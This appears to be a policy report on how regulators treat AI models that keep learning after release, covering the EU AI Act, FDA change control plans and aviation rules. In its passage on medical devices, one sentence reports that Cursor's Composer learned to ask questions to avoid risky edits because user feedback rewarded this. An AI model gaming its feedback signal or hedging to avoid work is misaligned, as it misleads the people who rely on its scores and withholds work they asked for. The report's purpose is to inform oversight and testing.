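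OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better prompting and supporting software may later get more out of the same model. The same caution would make sense for a model that learns in use, but the framework's chapter on risk assessment doesn't discuss such models. The chapter lists self-improvement among the sources of loss of control and treats it as a danger to test for, whereas a provider that ships an update rule has chosen to let the model change. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and a certain amount of further learning could be one of them.

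Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) summarises the framework's approach to dangerous capabilities, the security of weights and safety incidents. The summary doesn't specify when a changed model must be tested again, and it doesn't mention learning in use. In the same post, Anthropic proposes a federal law under which developers would publish a system card, a document summarising a model's tests and safeguards. They would update the card "if models are substantially modified", but the post doesn't define that phrase.

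Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, includes protocols meant to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's lifecycle, according to the company's safety page. The clearest trigger for an assessment is in version 3, as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and the framework also mentions "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" as grounds for an assessment. Version 3.1 restructured the risk management section. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an overall improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

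A trigger based on new capabilities is somewhat circular for a model that learns in use, because the developer has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. Before an ordinary release, the developer knows that it has trained something new and can guess how much better it will be. It has no such cue to test a model that learns continually unless it also runs tests on a schedule, as the EU Code's trigger points require.

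In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The example model's shared updates would take about two years to increase raw compute sixfold. The three-month limit would have required around eight rounds of tests by then.

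## Changes planned in advance under the EU AI Act

Under EU law, a general-purpose model remains the same model while its provider keeps training it. The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A later change can require a new assessment unless the provider planned for it in the original one. A high-risk system may therefore keep learning, but its provider must describe in advance what could change as it learns.

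### The test for a high-risk system

A change that requires a new assessment is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines the term, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* includes the full definition. It comes down to three questions:

1. Did the change happen after the system went on the market or into service?
2. Did it go beyond what the provider had "foreseen or planned" in the initial conformity assessment?
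3. Did it affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the purpose for which the provider had assessed it?

A change is substantial only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The requirements in the third question include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if its current user just keeps using it. The provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, which lets manufacturers skip tests of anything the modification didn't affect. This probably saves little work when the product is a neural network, because retraining can affect any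 part of its behaviour.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires that documentation to describe in detail the planned changes and the technical means that will keep the system compliant.

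The exception looks redundant because Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes, but in practice it may require more of the providers of learning systems. A provider could claim to have "foreseen" a change merely because it knew that the system would learn, whereas "pre-determined" suggests that the provider decided what the learning could change. Providers cannot know in advance which weights a system will learn, so they can only set the update rule and the range within which performance may vary. The Act therefore relies here on two of the five criteria for a model staying the same, namely the same update rule and behaviour within the same limits.

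*Recital 128*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the exception, is worded slightly more strictly than the articles. It requires the provider to have "assessed" the planned changes as well as determined them. It also applies to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition requires that compliance "is affected". A cautious provider would follow the recital's wording.

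The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so it is debatable whether the exception covers a system that its provider retrains once a month. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) reads the exception as covering both periodic retraining and learning during use, as long as the provider sets the limits beforehand. Even if that reading is wrong, retraining that the provider had planned would not be a substantial modification under Article 3(23).

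### A plan for a hiring tool

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Suppose the provider retrains this tool every month on its customers' decisions about whom to interview, and sends all customers the new version. The Act sets no template for a plan, but the provider might write something like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the plan | What the provider might write |
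|---|---|
| What may change | The weights of the ranking model, but not the kinds of data it reads or the jobs it covers |
| Training data | Recruiters' decisions on applicants for entry-level jobs over the past 12 months |
| Procedure | One retraining a month, with fixed code and settings |
| Test | 5,000 past applications that independent reviewers have graded |
| Accuracy limit | The tool agrees with the reviewers at least 80% of the time (84% at the first assessment) |
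| Fairness limit | The tool shortlists women at no less than 85% of the rate for men (92% at the first assessment) |
| If a version fails | Customers keep the previous version while the provider investigates |
| Records | Each version's weights, training data and test results |

The test uses independent reviewers because recruiters mostly interview people the tool ranked highly, so recruiters' decisions partly repeat the tool's earlier rankings. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. If the test measured agreement with recruiters instead, the tool could improve its score by copying their biases.

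Suppose the March retraining raises agreement with the reviewers from 84% to 85% and lowers women's shortlisting rate from 92% to 89% of men's. Both figures are within the limits, so the plan covers the change and the provider can release the new version without another assessment, even though the gap between women and men has widened slightly.

The change in Schnurr's main example would fall outside the plan. The retailer starts using the tool to decide which employees to promote, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification because it changes the tool's purpose and adds data and functions that nobody assessed. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified tool and have to get it through a new conformity assessment.

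Schnurr also describes cases that the Act doesn't clearly settle. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page supplied by the vendor. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model the tool runs on.

Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for if that model learns in use. If the hiring tool ran on the example model with shared updates, the model's weights would change every day without the tool's provider doing anything. The general-purpose model would legally still be the same model, but the hiring tool might have undergone a substantial modification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, helps a little by adding AI models to the components for which a supplier must agree in writing to provide information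 and technical access. The hiring tool's provider could use that agreement to ask for a frozen version of the model, or at least for notice of changes.

The plan in the table suits shared updates, because the provider has one new version to test each month. With retained updates, the provider would need to test a separate version for each employer. It could run all of them on the same 5,000 applications, but it would struggle to check how each version performed on real applicants. An employer that shortlists 20 people a month produces too little data to tell a ratio of 92% from one of 85%. Discarded updates are the easiest to plan for, because the tool returns to the assessed weights after each request, though the provider would need to run its tests with the updates switched on.

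### Can a plan be too broad?

A provider might try to avoid ever needing a new assessment by planning for almost any change. For a hiring tool, no outside body would have to approve such a plan. Hiring is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, which don't depend on a product being regulated already. The European Parliament and Council note that outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems on that list, while providers assess the other systems themselves. In the United States, by contrast, the regulator approves a medical device's change plan.

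A wider range of planned changes is harder to justify, however. The exception removes the need for a new assessment but not the duty to comply, so the provider needs evidence that the system would meet the requirements anywhere within the range. If a plan let the hiring tool's accuracy fall to 60%, the provider would have to defend 60% as accurate enough for choosing whom to interview. The Act also requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so customers might well learn that accuracy could be that low.

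A broad plan can also be good for customers. Schnurr points out that the scope of the first assessment determines who has to deal with later changes. If the vendor assesses the hiring tool for every option on its settings page, a retailer can adjust the settings freely. If the vendor assesses only the defaults, a retailer that changes them might make a substantial modification and become a provider. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the vendor but leaves that risk with customers, who know less about the tool.

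Small changes can also add up. Suppose the plan only required that the fairness ratio fall by no more than one point from one version to the next. Every version could then pass while the ratio fell from 92% to 80% in a year. Under the fixed limit of 85%, the provider would have to stop after seven steps. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether minor updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, but would weigh this against the extra paperwork and otherwise keep routine updates outside the regime. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the series of papers or gave input to it, and companies that update software often would benefit from keeping routine updates outside the regime. However, the periodic check would constrain those companies, and it addresses a real gap.

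The objection succeeds against a plan that describes only how the system learns. "The tool will learn from recruiters' decisions", for example, rules out no outcome. But Article 43(4) refers to planned changes in the system "and its performance", so a plan without performance limits arguably doesn't qualify for the exception. The objection is much weaker against a plan with fixed limits and regular tests, though these catch only problems the provider measures. Under the plan in the table, the provider would not detect that the tool had begun to rank older applicants lower.

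### When a planned update upsets other systems

An update can stay within the plan for its own system and still cause problems in other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications from surgery. A second suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with high-risk patients. A third monitors patients on the ward, with more sensitive alarms for high-risk patients and less sensitive ones for the rest to limit false alarms. A fourth uses the ward monitor's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

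The vendor of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on newer data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the hospital counts any risk above 10% as high, and one patient's estimated risk falls from 12% to 8%. The patient moves to the low-risk group, so the ward monitor waits longer before raising an alarm. The monitor's vendor chose the alarm settings using the old scores and may never have tested them on patients like this one. The new score may well be more accurate, but the monitor could still work less well with it.

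The combined risk from the four systems has changed, though perhaps none of them has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But the vendor of the risk estimator may not know which systems use its scores. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should tell one another about modifications. Only the hospital is sure to know how the systems are connected, so a sensible plan would at least require the vendor to warn the hospital before each update.

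### Update opacity

Planned updates can also mislead the people who use a system. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even expert users can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. A recruiter might enter the same CV in February and March and find that the applicant has dropped from fifth place to thirtieth. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading without anyone noticing.

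Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with an invented system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait and observe. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the system. Overall accuracy improves a little and stays within the assessed limits. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor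 knew what had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley reject both telling users about every update, which would overwhelm them, and telling them nothing. They propose that the provider choose a set of measurements before release, such as accuracy, robustness and performance for particular groups, and divide the possible results into levels. A drop to a lower level calls for action such as a rollback or a new assessment. Within a level, the provider tells users about an update if

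Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

where m(t₀) is the list of measurements at release, m(t) is the list after the update, Δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is a threshold that the provider sets for that use. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. In the hiring example, the March update changed accuracy by 0.01 and the fairness ratio by 0.03, so the distance is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.03, the provider would have to tell recruiters about the update, although it would not need a new assessment.

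The notice would vary by recipient. Doctors in the stroke example would see a short banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, with a summary one click away. Auditors would get the full record. The system would also log the hospital's acknowledgement of the notice, so that an investigator could later establish who knew about the change.

The proposal would close a gap in the Act, which mainly addresses whether a system still complies. The proposal also catches slow drift, because it compares each version with the original release. But users compare a new version with the one they were using before. Suppose one update raises the fairness ratio from 0.92 to 0.94 and the next lowers it to 0.90, and nothing else changes. Each version is only 0.02 from the original, so neither triggers a notice, even though recruiters experience a change of 0.04 at the second update.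 Comparing each version with the previous one as well would catch this change.

Choosing the measurements is harder. In the stroke example, a provider that measured only overall accuracy would have seen a small improvement and told nobody. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the right measurements and thresholds. They leave it to future work to test whether such notices help people use a system better. They also focus on changes over time, but when a system retains updates, two hospitals could get different answers from the "same" system on the same day.

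### Machinery and product liability

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more specific about learning. Its list of safety components includes those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a sensor system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. An outside body has to assess these components before sale. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must not be able to alter its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A machine that learns on the factory floor needs limits that hold at every moment because its manufacturer can't test each new version and withhold a bad one, as a hiring tool's provider can.

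The Machinery Regulation also requires a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload. This log would record the manufacturer's updates but miss changes a component makes to its own weights, because those involve no upload. To trace them, an investigator would have to rely on a separate record of the data behind the system's safety decisions, which needs to go back only one year.

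The Digital Omnibus takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43 is not on the list of AI Act provisions that the additions must reflect, so the exception for learning systems doesn't carry over automatically. But the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer planned.

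The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product causes harm. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under their control, so a company that keeps updating a learning system can't escape liability just by showing that the system learned the defect after sale. Staying within a change plan isn't a defence in itself either.

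The plan can still affect how long the company remains liable. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period, and the directive's preamble says that continuous learning can amount to one. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. If the AI Act treats a learned change as planned, the period presumably doesn't restart, and someone harmed in a system's eleventh year by something it learned in its tenth could have no claim under the directive. The directive doesn't help rejected job applicants, since it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination alone.

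### Dates and guidance

The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, left the definition of substantial modification and the exception for learning systems unchanged but postponed the related duties. The requirements for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

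Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a system that learns. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change in design with a substantial modification. But the test for substantial modification compares a change with what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, which an older system never had. On one reading, all the system's learning is therefore unplanned, and it loses the exemption once the learning affects compliance. On another, learning under the same update rule leaves the design unchanged, so a provider that released a hiring tool in November 2027 could let it learn for years without writing a plan. The Omnibus seems to support the second reading,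 since its preamble continues the exemption "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but the Act sets no deadline for them. In May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). A month later Schnurr described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. Schnurr recommends that they include examples of changes that are and aren't substantial, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does. For systems that learn, it would be more useful to know whether a plan must contain numerical limits and which earlier version the provider should compare the changed system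 with.

Technical standards could also answer some of these questions, but only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission does not have to publish its guidance and template for monitoring systems after sale until September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply.

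## Medical devices: approving future changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a medical device maker's change plan, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), before the maker can use it. This is stricter than the EU's rule for hiring tools, which lets the provider decide for itself whether its plan is good enough.

### From locked algorithms to approved plans

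A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, while an adaptive algorithm changes as it learns from new data, so the same scan could get a different result next month. US device law suits locked algorithms better because a manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network is often such a change, so the maker of an adaptive algorithm might have to apply for every update.

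In April 2019 an FDA discussion paper proposed that a manufacturer describe the changes it planned, and how it would control them, in its original application. Congress gave the idea a clear legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes, and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

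The FDA finalised its advice on change plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 brief, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, refers to the August 2025 version. The advice isn't binding, but a company that ignores it has to convince the agency some other way. According to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA also planned to finalise guidance that year on change plans for medical devices of all kinds.

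### What one plan allows

Fibresolve is a program that examines CT scans of the lungs to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 related ones. For each scan, it reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". In November 2025, the FDA cleared a change plan for Fibresolve (FDA, 2025). Like every such plan, it has three parts.

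- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer may make. Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve, may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs other than the scan, such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. The program's purpose has to stay the same.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The manufacturer chooses the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from its developers. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.
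- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. For Fibresolve, the main risk is the same for all three changes, namely that a new version could be less accurate or work less well on new patients.

The FDA's public summary of the plan contains no numerical limits, only a requirement that a new version be "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The numbers come from *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested versions 1 and 2 of the program on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out.

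| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of IPF patients it flags) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it doesn't flag) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity, with 95% confidence interval | No worse than −10 points | | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity, with 95% confidence interval | No worse than −10 points | | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

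Version 2 passed because even the low ends of the two intervals were well above −10. The two versions disagreed about 10 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight and version 1 about two. Those two would have been better off without the update, although it was an improvement on average.

The fixed 30% floor limits how far performance can fall, even if a company could use the 10-point margin again with every update. A version has to clear the floor by more than chance would explain. With 83 IPF patients and the usual 5% significance level, that takes 33 correct results, or about 40%. Version 1 had 34, so a later version could get only one fewer right on this test.

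The FDA also recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, whereas EU law leaves open which version to compare against.

But the limits are only as good as the original test, and the FDA had doubts about that test. In the *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its decision on version 1, the agency disagreed with the study's pass marks. The company had compared the program's sensitivity with that of a panel of doctors whose strict criteria flagged few patients, and its specificity with a fixed 80%, well below the panel's 96%. Both choices favoured the program. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018. The FDA concluded that Fibresolve offered a "small probable benefit" and ordered a further study after release.

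Version 2 passed its test on the same old scans, so the test can't settle those doubts. Only 137 of the 300 patients had scans with slices thin enough for the program's approved use. Among those patients, version 2 had a specificity of 84.5% (confidence interval 76.0% to 90.4%), so its true specificity in approved use may be below 80%.

If a manufacturer doesn't follow its plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company makes a change that its plan allows but needs a new application because it has to use a different method from the planned one to establish the right answers in the test.

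### How many devices have a plan?

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

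Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed radiology, the field with the most AI devices. It found that 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices it identified, about 4%, had plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025.

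These figures can't all be right. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 add up to 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database and its summary of the device contained conflicting information, which the reviewers had to resolve by hand. But on any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan, so their makers must apply again before making a significant change.

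The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. The reviewers found no public summary that included continuous performance monitoring or a set level of decline that would trigger retraining. Some companies may include these in the confidential parts of their plans. A plan without them allows a manufacturer to update a model but doesn't require it to check whether the model needs updating.

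### Automatic and local changes

The FDA's guidance covers continuous learning, in which software changes the model without a person's involvement. The FDA calls these changes automatic. A plan should state which changes are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every device gets the same change. If devices will change differently across hospitals or patients, the plan should explain which local conditions justify the differences. For automatic changes, the agency suggests "boundaries or guardrails" and advises companies to discuss them with it before applying.

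The agency promises only to "consider" plans with automatic changes. It recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Such a plan is hard to write if the manufacturer doesn't know what the device will learn. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the reissued guidance is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

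Local changes are easier to approve. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, tests it, and installs the new version only at the hospitals that need it. A single authorisation then covers different weights at different hospitals. These changes are not automatic, because the manufacturer tests each version before any patient depends on it.

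A hospital could also do the retraining. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional body for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a hospital that starts recording two more blood measurements and retrains its own copy of a sepsis prediction program to use them. If the manufacturer has already shown that these inputs work and the hospital follows the manufacturer's protocol, the manufacturer remains responsible for the device. If an EU hospital deliberately goes beyond those limits, it takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This rule depends on what the hospital changed, so even a very small amount of training could make it responsible. The EU rule for general-purpose models instead depends mainly on how much compute the modifier used.

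None of these studies identifies an authorised device that learns continuously under a plan. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of medical AI, reports that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and that any change needs controlled testing, even if a plan allows it. Devices can still differ from patient to patient in limited ways, as some insulin pumps do by adjusting a few dosing settings to each wearer's recent needs. Their makers can test the full range of these adjustments before release, which nobody can do for a network with billions of changing weights.

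The modification protocol is probably the main obstacle to continuous learning, because each new version has to pass the protocol's tests before anyone uses it. Software could run the tests automatically and hold back any version that failed, so a device could in principle update itself every night. It couldn't update itself halfway through reading a scan, because the patient's result would then depend on weights that hadn't passed the tests.

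### Identifying the changed device

Most medical devices in the United States carry a unique device identifier, a code that the manufacturer also enters in a public database. The fixed part of the code, called the device identifier, specifies the version or model. The rest identifies the individual item or batch, for example by a serial or lot number. When a change creates a new version or model, the manufacturer has to assign a new device identifier.

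Under the identifier regulations, devices are the same version or model if their specifications, performance, size and composition are "within limits set by the labeler", which is usually the manufacturer. Two sets of weights can therefore share a device identifier if both fall within the manufacturer's limits. This is close to treating a model as unchanged while its behaviour stays within fixed limits, except that the company chooses the limits. A retrained Fibresolve with similar accuracy might well keep its device identifier, while a version that also needs the patient's lung function looks more like a new model.

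Labels fill some of the gap. The FDA recommends that a device's label mention the plan, describe the changes made so far and give the device's current performance. The label should also reflect any changes specific to the user's site, but not describe changes that haven't reached the user's version yet. The plan has its own version number, which the FDA includes in its authorisation letter.

An investigator would also need to know which model produced a particular result, and a product's version number may not show this. Version 2 of Fibresolve passes a case to the version 1 model if the patient's forced vital capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients in the study. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will show version information to users reviewing a device's output. For Fibresolve, a useful answer would be to name the model in every report.

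When new devices are compared with an existing one, US law still treats the original version as the device. Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer has to compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Patients can use a changed version without a new FDA review, but it can serve as the comparison for other devices only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

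### Japan and the EU

Japan has had a similar procedure, called IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a company's plan, and the company then notifies the regulator each time it makes a planned change. In the United States, the manufacturer generally records the change only in its own files. Japan's approach gives the regulator a list of versions, which would help after an accident, but a device that changed every day would require many notices.

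The EU's medical device law has no such procedure yet, although the AI Act, a separate law, makes an exception for changes planned in advance. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell devices whose models never change. The proposed reform would introduce change plans, but only for changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on change plans for software, meant to bring countries' rules closer together.

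### Could the example model have a plan?

The example model isn't a medical device, because its provider doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment. But a regulator could borrow the FDA's method. The provider would then have to write a description of modifications, a protocol and an impact assessment for a model that learns from everything its users send.

The first difficulty is the model's purpose. A change plan has to keep a device within its intended use, and a device can exceed that use by improving. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a hospital monitor that raises an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. After retraining, the monitor can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because its plan had no tests for predictions. The example model has no intended use that a new ability could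 exceed, so if it became much better at chemistry in April, that would be an ordinary improvement to a product that answers questions about anything.

The provider could avoid this problem by writing a separate plan for each product. A version for drafting hospital discharge letters has a clear purpose, and a reviewer could decide which changes fit it. But this wouldn't help with the general model, which most people would still be using.

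It would also be hard to tell whether an update had made the model worse. In the Fibresolve study, specialists had diagnosed each patient from the full medical record, with about a year of clinical information on average, and 94.7% of patients had also had tissue removed for examination. Most requests to the example model, such as one for advice on a difficult letter, have no correct answer to compare with. Users' reactions are a poor substitute, as Cursor found when Composer learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits. The provider could test the model on mathematics, programming and dangerous requests, where graders can usually agree on what makes a good response, but the plan would then limit changes only in those areas.

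Even a simple test becomes impractical if the provider has to repeat it for every new set of weights. Suppose the released model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and the plan requires at least 98%. If an updated model still refuses 99%, the provider would need to test it on about 1,000 prompts to have roughly an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its refusal rate is above 98%.

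| Variant | New sets of weights a day | Test prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Shared updates, merged daily | 1 | 1,000 |
| Retained updates, each user's copy tested daily | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Discarded updates | 100 million | 100 billion |

Testing shared updates would take almost no work, while testing every retained copy would take 50 times as many prompts as users send. For discarded updates, the provider would also have to pause each answer about ten times to run the tests. In practice, a plan for retained or discarded updates would have to rely on the update rule and its guardrails, and most of the weights used to answer users would go untested. The FDA's guidance leaves room for such a plan, but the agency would need good evidence that the guardrails worked.

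A plan for shared updates is more realistic. The provider could commit to one merge a day under a fixed update rule, test each merged version against both the January release and the previous day's version, and keep the old version in use if the new one failed. It would regularly need new test questions, because reusing the same hidden test every day would gradually favour versions that happened to do well on it. The FDA already asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they use test data more than once.

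The description of modifications would still be weak. "The model will learn from whatever users send" is not a specific change, so a reviewer following the FDA's advice would probably reject it. The provider could offer firm limits on a few measurable behaviours, which would be useful for dangerous requests, but it couldn't describe the future model the way Imvaria described version 2 of Fibresolve.

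The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices based on generative AI, which raise some of the same problems. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the idea, the agency suggested judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A general model could be low on both scales when it explains a leaflet and high on both when it orders a drug, so each use would need its own rating. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

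## Aircraft and road vehicles: freezing the weights before approval

Aviation regulators are stricter than the FDA and, for now, approve only models that have finished learning. A manufacturer can train a neural network on any amount of data but must freeze the weights before approval. The aircraft then flies with those weights until the manufacturer installs a new approved version. The rules for road vehicles are less explicit. They tie an approval to a software number, which can stay the same when the software changes.

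### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. Engineers train learned AI beforehand and assess the finished version as part of the aircraft's design. The maker can still collect data in flight and train a new version on the ground, but each version has to pass a safety assessment, so the pace of updates depends on how quickly the maker can assess them.

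The March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, which it defines as learning during operations that continuously updates the model's parameters. EASA also limits which software can use frozen models. Aviation engineers grade software from A to E by how serious a failure would be, with A for catastrophic failures. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only below level B.

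These documents are guidance, and binding rules are still to come. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that, at this stage, "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified ...". Manufacturers would instead train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. This is stricter than the AI Act, which lets a high-risk system keep learning if its provider determined the changes in advance.

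In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Neither addition necessarily allows learning in flight, because engineers can train a system with reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze its weights. The announcement doesn't mention online learning. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and listed configuration control (tracking exactly which version is installed) as part of AI assurance.

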